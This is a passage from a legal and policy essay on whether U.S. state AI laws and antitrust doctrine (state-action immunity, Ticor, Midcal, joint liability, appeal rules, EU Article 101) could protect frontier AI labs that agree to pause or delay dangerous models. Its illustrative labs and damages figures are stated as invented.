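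### Powers that look stronger than they are

New York's filing requirement resembles a licence, but the statute does not authorize the office to refuse a filing because a model is dangerous. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer that does not file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for filing.

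When the governor signed the first version, Government Technology reported that the new office would "assess" large developers. Under the final text, the state's only assessment of these developers is a fee to cover their share of the office's costs.

The New York office's power to make rules is more promising. The office may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so it could probably make labs disclose their safety agreements without a new statute. It would then receive reports but have no veto, roughly like Oregon's medical board in *Patrick*. A rule giving it a veto would probably go beyond what the legislature authorised.

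The Illinois audit looks most like supervision, because an outsider examines what a lab has done. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the lab, and the lab cannot make payment depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the lab has met the Act's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The audits confirm that companies comply with "their own standards", as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it, so a lab with a weak framework could pass every year.

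The auditor is also a private firm that the lab hires. It gives its report to the lab, which then has 30 days to send the state a copy and may redact that copy to protect trade secrets and security. If officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. Legislators seem to have expected that officials might obtain an unredacted copy, because another clause exempts any such copy in the state's possession from public disclosure, but the Act gives officials no power to demand one.

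### How the laws measure up

The three states will have some useful information about each lab, but their AI laws don't require a lab to hand over a contract with a rival. The laws also don't expressly allow officials to inspect a model or question a lab's staff. An attorney general could obtain evidence through a lawsuit, but usually long after a joint delay had begun.

The statutes require officials to review reports of past incidents at individual companies. They contain no standard for judging a safety agreement, which is a plan for what several companies will do, so reviewing incident reports is not the substantive review of an agreement that courts require.

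Existing state AI laws do not give officials the power to veto agreements between labs or approve them in writing. The states' annual reports must present incidents in anonymised and aggregated form, so they could hardly serve as reasoned decisions about a particular group of labs. Officials in New York and Illinois can hold a hearing on a missing or false disclosure statement, but finding that a company omitted a detail such as an address does not amount to approving its agreements.

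The laws are strongest on continuing oversight, since officials receive the summaries about four times a year and developers must review their frameworks at least annually. But in *Ticor*, the Supreme Court required state officials to have shaped the restraint themselves, and they don't do that by regularly reading about a company's risks.

### Would complying with these laws protect a joint agreement?

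Under *Fisher*, labs don't need immunity merely to obey these laws, but they do need it for a joint agreement. The statutes give them very little basis for claiming it.

All three laws preserve everyone's duties under other law, which would include the Sherman Act. California and New York also declared that greater transparency can advance competition, so a court would struggle to find a policy of displacing competition in their statutes.

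Two phrases in these laws do not authorize rivals to coordinate, though a lawyer might argue that they do. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, but this only means that a group can be a developer with duties under the law. All three states also require large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. That requirement may be based on the assumption that companies will discuss good practice, but it is far from permitting them to delay their products together.

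The labs could also try writing their agreement into their frameworks. Suppose each published a promise to stop work whenever any lab's model failed a certain test. The attorney general could then seek a penalty from a lab that broke its promise, and the labs might argue that the state had adopted the rule. But this arrangement would have the same flaw as the one in *Midcal*, because the state would be enforcing terms that the labs had chosen. A plaintiff could also use the matching public promises as evidence of an agreement.

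Suppose the four labs in the invented example, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm, made their virus-test agreement in Illinois in 2028 under the present law. Birch's framework might say that it stops work on any model that scores 60. An auditor could confirm that Birch did stop, and the emergency management agency would receive a redacted copy of the audit. But no official would have to read the labs' contract, ask whether the pass mark should be 50, or decide whether Cedar's model was similar enough to Birch's to stop as well. If a subscriber sued, the labs could not show that Illinois had decided anything about their agreement, even though it knew a good deal about each of them.

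### A statute that does claim immunity

California took a more direct approach with ride-hail drivers in AB 1340, enacted in 2025. The law lets drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft organise and bargain jointly, even though they are independent contractors. Competing contractors who agree on what to charge are ordinarily fixing prices, so the arrangement needs an antitrust exemption. The statute provides that the "state-action antitrust exemption shall apply" and gives the state's Public Employment Relations Board a role in the process.

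Bona Law, an antitrust law firm, argues in *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity?* (2025) that this will fail. It calls the board's role "administrative, not substantive", because the board neither regulates the prices nor reviews their effect on competition. In its view, California has let private parties collude and then declared that federal law does not apply, which *Parker* forbids.

The firm relies heavily on *Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle* (2018), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused immunity to a similar city ordinance. Washington State had authorised cities to regulate hired transport for safety and reliability but had not addressed replacing competition with joint bargaining. The court also held that private participation required supervision by the state, which a city could not provide.

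The comparison is only partly persuasive. California has a better case than Seattle on clear articulation because it is a state, it has named its own board, and AB 1340 explicitly addresses joint bargaining. The criticism of the board is more serious. If the board only runs the bargaining process, the drivers have much the same problem as the doctors in *Patrick*. Most of the objection disappears if the board can reject a deal because its rates do not serve the state's policy, and uses that power after studying the rates.

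Bona Law also argues that federal law overrides AB 1340, and that opponents could ask a court to rule that it does before any bargaining begins. But the firm quotes the Ninth Circuit's view that state-action immunity is a defence to that claim, so this argument also depends largely on state supervision.

The dispute shows that legislators cannot create immunity for AI companies merely by declaring it in a statute. They should also have the agency authorise each agreement by order, rather than authorise any in the statute itself. Opponents would then find it harder to argue that the statute permits illegal conduct before the agency has approved anything. The Seattle case also confirms that SB 53 gives the labs little antitrust protection, because regulating an industry for safety does not permit the companies in it to collude.

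### What a new statute would need

Besides a clear statement of policy, a statute that protected safety agreements would need provisions on at least eight matters:

1. **Filing.** The labs must submit the whole agreement, including side letters and the rules of any joint committee. Terms they leave out get no protection.
2. **Criteria.** The agency needs a standard for approval. The legislature could borrow the definition of catastrophic risk that the three states already share, and add how much weight to give to losses for subscribers and smaller developers.
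3. **A written order.** Nothing takes effect until the agency approves it and gives reasons. If the agency misses its deadline, the filing lapses.
4. **Amendment and revocation.** The agency can change terms before it approves them, and can alter or withdraw the order if the evidence changes.
5. **Evidence.** The agency can demand unredacted test results, access to models and answers from staff, and can keep secrets in a sealed record.
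6. **Funding.** New York and Illinois already provide for charging large developers for the cost of running their laws. For safety agreements, only the labs that apply should pay, and the fee should be the same whether the agency approves or refuses.
7. **Renewal.** Every approval has an end date. New York's disclosure statements can last two years, which would be far too long for an agreement about models that developers replace every few months.
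8. **Independence.** Nobody who works for a lab, is on leave from one or owns shares in one may make the decision, and no industry body can override it.

Some of these provisions follow from the Supreme Court's constant requirements in *North Carolina Dental*. Most of the others are meant to ensure that officials can meet those requirements. For example, the Court has never required a sealed record or a particular funding source, but both could help an agency avoid Connecticut's failure in *Ticor*.

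New York could probably adapt its current law most easily. Its AI office is part of a department that already regulates banks and insurers, and the office can make rules and bill the labs. California and Illinois send reports to emergency management officials, who usually prepare for disasters and have little reason to know whether a commercial agreement shuts out a competitor. Either state could assign the supervision to another body.

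A state could get some of its evidence from other states. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to send confidential safety reports to other states. He notes that labs often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The reports could help an agency check what the labs told it, although summaries written by the labs would not replace the agency's own tests.

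Feldman and colleagues claim that any state can permit safety coordination. The existing laws do not contradict this, since a legislature that has chosen transparency can later go further. But most of the eight provisions concern what officials must do after the legislature has given permission, and those duties would require the state to spend money and accept blame.

### Whether states would pass it

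Recent experience suggests that a strong statute would face resistance. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) of the Associated Press reports that state lawmakers have retreated from broader AI bills that governors vetoed or otherwise derailed as too onerous for the industry. New York's legislature first passed an audit requirement like Illinois's, but it disappeared during months of negotiation. NYU Stern reports that the industry heavily influenced those talks. A New York State Senate (2026) bill from May that would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act went to committee.

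A law on safety agreements might meet less opposition from the labs, because only those that wanted immunity would have to apply. The labs' customers and smaller rivals would have more reason to object. The labs might lobby for easy approval, although they would not get immunity if this left the agency too weak to supervise them.

Congress could remove the basis for such a scheme by preempting state AI law, but Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported on 26 October 2026 that there was still no comprehensive federal statute. A December 2025 executive order led the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Andy Jung, writing in June for the Washington Legal Foundation, described Congress as gridlocked. One bipartisan draft he discusses would block state rules aimed at model development for three years but leave states free to govern deployment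 and distribution. Under that draft, a state might still be able to approve a joint delay in release but not a joint pause in training.

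## What do the companies risk if supervision proves inadequate?

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ticor*, companies that claim state-action immunity must prove that they qualify for it. If subscribers sued over an agreement that a state agency had approved, they would have to prove that the labs agreed to a restraint, that it was illegal and that it cost them money. The labs would have to prove that the agency had supervised the agreement adequately. Without evidence that an official considered a particular delay, they would probably lose immunity for that delay. The Court also called the immunity "disfavored", so the labs should not expect courts to resolve doubts in their favour.

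A judge would decide whether the supervision was adequate, perhaps years after the agency signed its order. An official might assure the labs that the agency had studied their test results, then admit under oath that nobody had read them. The labs could not have prevented that. The Court in *Ticor* did not ask whether the title insurers honestly believed that the states were reviewing their fees, so a lab's good-faith reliance on a signed approval would probably not be a defence by itself.

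Labs that lose immunity could still win the case, because the plaintiffs would have to prove a violation. But the labs would have made that easier by filing a complete written agreement among competitors to get approval. The plaintiffs could request that file instead of piecing an agreement together from essays and interviews, as the *Buist* plaintiffs have to do.

### Who could sue, and for what

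Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, private plaintiffs can sue for treble damages within four years of when their claim arises. The federal government can also recover three times its loss when it is the injured customer. Foreign governments usually recover only their actual loss.

Under the U.S. Code's *Injunctive relief for private parties* (2024) section, people can ask a court to stop a violation that threatens to harm them, before any harm occurs. A subscriber could therefore challenge an agreed six-month delay in releasing a model during its first week. An injunction would normally bar the labs from carrying out their agreement, but each lab could still independently decide to hold back its own model.

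The U.S. Code's *Actions by State attorneys general* section lets any state's attorney general sue on behalf of that state's residents. If New York approved an agreement under a state programme, the attorney general of Texas could still sue on behalf of Texan subscribers, and would have no political reason to defend New York's officials.

The Justice Department can seek an injunction or bring criminal charges, since violations of the Sherman Act are crimes. Charges seem unlikely against companies that filed their agreement openly with a state, but a secret side deal would make them more likely. The FTC can order the companies to stop the illegal conduct. If the federal government wins a final judgment, private plaintiffs can generally use it as initial proof of the violation, and the companies would then have to rebut it.

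Private suits may well be the greatest danger, since they ended the title insurers' rating bureaus before the FTC filed its complaint.

### One lab could owe the whole amount

Antitrust defendants are jointly and severally liable, so a plaintiff can collect the entire judgment from any one of them. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a defendant who paid could make the others contribute. A construction company had sued a concrete maker near New Orleans for fixing prices. The construction company believed that three competitors had also taken part, so the concrete maker wanted them to share the damages if it lost.

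The Court unanimously refused to allow contribution, which would have let a company that paid the damages recover a share from its co-conspirators. Nothing in the antitrust statutes provides for it, and the justices thought that Congress had tripled the damages to punish and deter wrongdoers, not to reduce their liability. Opponents of contribution had argued that companies would hesitate to join a conspiracy if any one of them might have to pay for all, a risk they compared to "Russian roulette". The Court also noted the concern that severe penalties can deter companies from legitimate agreements, but left Congress to weigh the two arguments.

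Suppose the four invented labs, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm, have 20 million paying subscribers between them, each paying $20 a month. A court then finds that an inadequately supervised delay was illegal and reduced the value of each subscription by $1 a month for six months.

1. Each subscriber lost $6, so the class lost $120 million.
2. The court triples that to $360 million and adds the plaintiffs' legal fees.
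3. Elm has only 1 million of the subscribers, who lost $6 million. The plaintiffs may still collect the full $360 million from Elm, which is 60 times its own customers' loss.
4. If the other three labs settle early for $20 million each, Elm still owes $300 million.

The last figure depends on the court tripling the loss before it subtracts any settlements, as the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in *Flintkote v. Lysfjord* (1957). If the court subtracted the settlements first, Elm would owe $180 million. A small lab therefore has a strong reason to settle quickly, even if it thinks the agency did its job.

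The loss of $1 a month is the weakest number here, because the plaintiffs would have to show what an unreleased model would have been worth to people who never used it, and many judges would want more than a guess. But the supervising agency may already have estimated what subscribers will lose, since the FTC expects to see such an estimate in a supervisor's file. That estimate would help the labs prove supervision. If they failed anyway, the plaintiffs could use it as a starting figure for damages.

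### The argument in Ticor about fairness

The U.S. Supreme Court justices argued about this risk in *Ticor*. Justice O'Connor attacked the decision, partly because identical conduct could be immune in one state and punished in another. She wrote that a company has no control over its regulator and probably won't know how closely officials are reading its filings. Given treble damages, she argued, companies with a choice "would be foolhardy" to take part in the state's programme, and those compelled to would be worse off still.

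O'Connor also thought that the test might penalise good proposals. If companies file a reasonable rate, officials have little to do except confirm that it meets the statute, and a court might later mistake their restraint for inactivity. Similarly, if the labs propose a safety agreement with a well-supported 90-day delay and the agency changes nothing, its file could look much as if it had approved the delay without review. An agency that agrees with the labs should therefore explain why it rejected delays of 60 and 120 days.

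Her last objection was that private plaintiffs would call state officials as witnesses and accuse them of neglecting their duties, which would strain already underfunded offices. At an AI agency with perhaps twenty specialists, a lawsuit could take up the time of several of them just when the agency had new models to assess.

Chief Justice Rehnquist mainly objected that judges would end up evaluating how well regulators did their jobs. He pointed out that in every earlier case since *Midcal* where the Court found supervision inadequate, officials had no authority to review or reject the private decision. *Ticor* was the first to depend on how far officials had used their authority, and the majority never specified how much would be enough. He predicted that companies would stop making joint filings, which would leave states with fewer ways to regulate.

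Justice Scalia voted with the majority but agreed with much of this. He expected the test to be "a fertile source of uncertainty" and to make some states abandon programmes entirely, because nobody would risk joining them. In his example, doctors whom a state invites to review their colleagues might not learn until after their own trial whether the state's supervision was active enough. He accepted these consequences because he saw no alternative under the existing doctrine, which nobody in the case had challenged. He also doubted that antitrust law should exempt state-sponsored collusion at all.

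### The majority's reply

Rehnquist and O'Connor argued in dissent that the decision would reduce states' freedom to regulate. Justice Kennedy answered largely by pointing out that Wisconsin, Montana and 34 other states had opposed the broad immunity that was supposed to help them. Arizona, whose supervision was also in dispute, signed their brief. Of the three states that now have frontier AI laws, New York also signed it, California supported the insurers, and Illinois joined neither group.

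Kennedy called broad immunity an "attractive nuisance", a legal term for a hazard that draws people in, such as an unfenced pool. If a state regulated an industry for its citizens' benefit, companies could try to use the regulation to protect a cartel. He thought that requiring only a clear statute might do little to stop them.

Rehnquist had a decent answer to part of this. His preferred test would still require a state to create, staff and fund a programme for approving joint rates, so the state could hardly grant immunity by accident. But his answer doesn't address a state that deliberately creates an office and then lets companies fill in the details without anyone checking them.

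O'Connor's point that companies may not know how well an agency supervises them is weaker for a safety agreement than for title insurance. Three or four labs that attend a hearing, answer questions and receive a reasoned order will know far more about the agency's work than an insurer waiting for 30 days to pass, though they can still be wrong about what officials did in private.

Scalia's example is the most worrying one for the labs. A state would create the programme because it wanted companies to take part, but a careful general counsel might advise against joining for the reason Scalia gave. According to Felstead, such a lawyer has to ask whether the company wants years of litigation, including follow-on class actions, even over a collaboration that a court might eventually uphold. If the most cautious labs stay out, the state loses a safety measure it wanted.

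Yet the majority is more persuasive about who should bear the risk. Subscribers cannot attend the labs' meetings or inspect the agency's evidence, and they bear the loss if nobody in government has checked the agreement. The labs can decline to proceed if the review looks inadequate.

### When the labs could appeal

If a judge in California rules early in a case that the labs have no immunity, the labs would probably have to litigate the rest of the case before they could appeal that ruling.

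The rule comes from a dispute over solar panels near Phoenix. The Salt River Project, a public body that sells electricity there, introduced prices that heavily penalised customers who generated some of their own power. SolarCity, which sold and leased rooftop panels, sued under the antitrust laws, alleging that applications to solar companies for new systems in the area then fell by 96 per cent. Salt River claimed state-action immunity, but the trial judge refused to dismiss the case because the details of the utility's legal authority and business were uncertain.

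Salt River appealed at once. A party can normally appeal only after a final judgment, but the collateral-order doctrine makes a narrow exception for a conclusive ruling on an important question that is separate from the merits, if an appeals court could not effectively review the ruling later. A ruling that rejects a defence can qualify if the defence protects a person from standing trial, because an appeal after the trial would be too late to provide that protection.

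State-action immunity protects a defendant from liability but not from trial, according to Judge Friedland (2017) in *SolarCity Corporation v. Salt River Project Agricultural Improvement and Power District*. She read *Parker* as a decision about what the Sherman Act prohibits. A defendant who says that a statute does not cover its conduct is denying liability, and an appeals court can correct a mistake about that after the trial. Salt River also argued that a lawsuit would distract public officials, but the Ninth Circuit held that this did not justify an appeal before trial.

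The Fourth and Sixth Circuits had reached the same result, and the Fifth and Eleventh had disagreed. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear Salt River's case in December 2017. Willamette Law Online's *Salt River Project Agricultural Improvement and Power District v. SolarCity Corporation* (2017) describes the question as whether public entities could appeal immediately, so even a win for Salt River might not have helped private companies. The Court never answered the question. SCOTUSblog's *Salt River Project Agricultural Improvement and Power District v. Tesla Energy Operations* records that the case ended in March 2018 under Rule 46, which covers dismissals the parties request.

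Labs would gain little by trying to move a case to one of the circuits that had allowed immediate appeals from a denial of state-action immunity. The full Eleventh Circuit abandoned that position in *SmileDirectClub v. Battle* (2021), and the Fifth had already held in *Acoustic Systems v. Wenger* (2000) that a private company could not use the collateral order exception to bring such an appeal.

A few other routes remain:

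- The trial judge can certify a ruling for early appeal, and the appeals court may then accept it. This suits a disputed point of law better than a dispute over what officials read. The American Antitrust Institute explains that Salt River's trial judge refused because the legal question did not seem close.
- A defendant can ask the appeals court for a writ of mandamus, an order to the trial judge, but courts reserve it for extraordinary cases.
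- The labs can appeal immediately if the judge grants an injunction against them. They can also ask the appeals court to review a decision to let the subscribers sue as a class.

The trial judge's decision therefore matters a great deal. Supervision is largely a question of fact, so the labs may not be able to settle it before the plaintiffs have obtained documents and questioned officials. If the labs finally won on appeal, they would avoid damages but would still have paid for years of litigation.

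The federal court hearing *Buist* must follow *SolarCity*, although the labs in *Buist* have no state approval to rely on. Plaintiffs in a later case could choose the same court, because federal law lets them sue a defendant wherever it resides, is found or has an agent. A federal judge in California could therefore decide whether New York's officials had supervised the agreement adequately if the defendant were a lab based in San Francisco.

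### What immunity would not cover

Under *Patrick*, even successful supervision protects only the conduct that the state approved. If an agency approved a 90-day pause and the labs continued it for 120 days, the last 30 days would have no protection. If the agency approved a pause on training and the labs informally extended it to sales, the pause on sales would also be unprotected.

The immunity also applies only to federal antitrust law, and most states have antitrust laws of their own. The supervising state can exempt the labs from its own law, but it is uncertain whether its approval would protect them under the laws of other states where they sell.

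Foreign competition law is a more obvious gap. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition in the EU, and its examples include agreements that limit production or technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a lab with $50 billion in annual turnover, the fine could reach $5 billion, far more than Elm's share of the invented judgment.

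*Parker* would not protect the labs in the European Union, because its reasoning concerns what Congress intended in the Sherman Act. The labs could argue for the exception in Article 101 for agreements that bring technical or economic progress. They would have to show, among other things, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit and that each restriction is indispensable. A good record from an American agency might help them show this, but the Commission would make its own assessment. The United Kingdom has a similar prohibition on anticompetitive agreements.

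Limiting an agreement to the United States might let the labs avoid the problem in a commercial dispute, but it would not work for a model that can help someone make a virus. If the labs held the model back in the United States but released it in Europe, the delay would protect very few people.

### How the labs can lower the risk

The labs cannot make officials diligent, but they can refuse to act until officials have been. Their agreement should include at least these terms:

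1. **No order, no duty.** No lab owes the others anything until the agency's written order takes effect, and then only on the terms in that order.
2. **A log of decisions.** Each entry gives the date, the evidence, the choice and the official who made it. The labs should keep the log for well over four years, because a claim might arise late in the agreement and the plaintiff would then have four years to sue.
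3. **Evidence without a request.** Each lab sends the agency any new result that bears on the restraint, including results that weaken the case for it. It sends them directly, so that its rivals do not see them.
4. **An automatic end.** The labs' duties stop if the order expires or the agency misses a scheduled review. Each lab then decides alone whether to continue.

The third term deals with a failure that companies can control. The title insurers could have promptly sent Wisconsin and Montana the data that state officials requested. Volunteering evidence would not have solved Connecticut's problem, but labs that see a gap in officials' authority can ask the legislature to close it before filing.

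The fourth, an automatic end to the pause if the review is late, is the hardest to accept. A court might forgive an infrequent lapse, so a lab might prefer to risk waiting a week or two for a late review rather than end a useful pause. An automatic end could also release every lab from its promise just when a dangerous model is ready. The agency can reduce this conflict by scheduling its review a month before the order expires, which leaves time to fix a delay. If the order expires without a review, each lab must decide for itself whether to continue the pause, and the labs must not agree informally to continue it together.

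The labs should read the state's order as sceptically as a plaintiff would. If it only repeats their filing and adds a signature, they should ask for reasons and wait for them. This may annoy officials who think they have finished, but it is much easier than asking them to remember their reasons at a trial.

The labs can address the problem of contribution with a judgment-sharing agreement, in which they promise in advance to divide any damages, for example by their share of subscribers. Elm's share would then be 5 per cent instead of the whole amount. The agreement would bind only the labs, so the plaintiffs could still collect everything from Elm, which would then have to recover the rest from its partners. Antitrust lawyers should draft the agreement carefully, since a promise that discourages anyone from settling could itself cause problems.

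They should also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they begin. A favourable reply would make a federal suit much less likely. If the department objected, the labs would at least learn why before they had delayed anything. They would still need state supervision, because the letter would not bind subscribers, courts or state attorneys general, and the department could change its mind.
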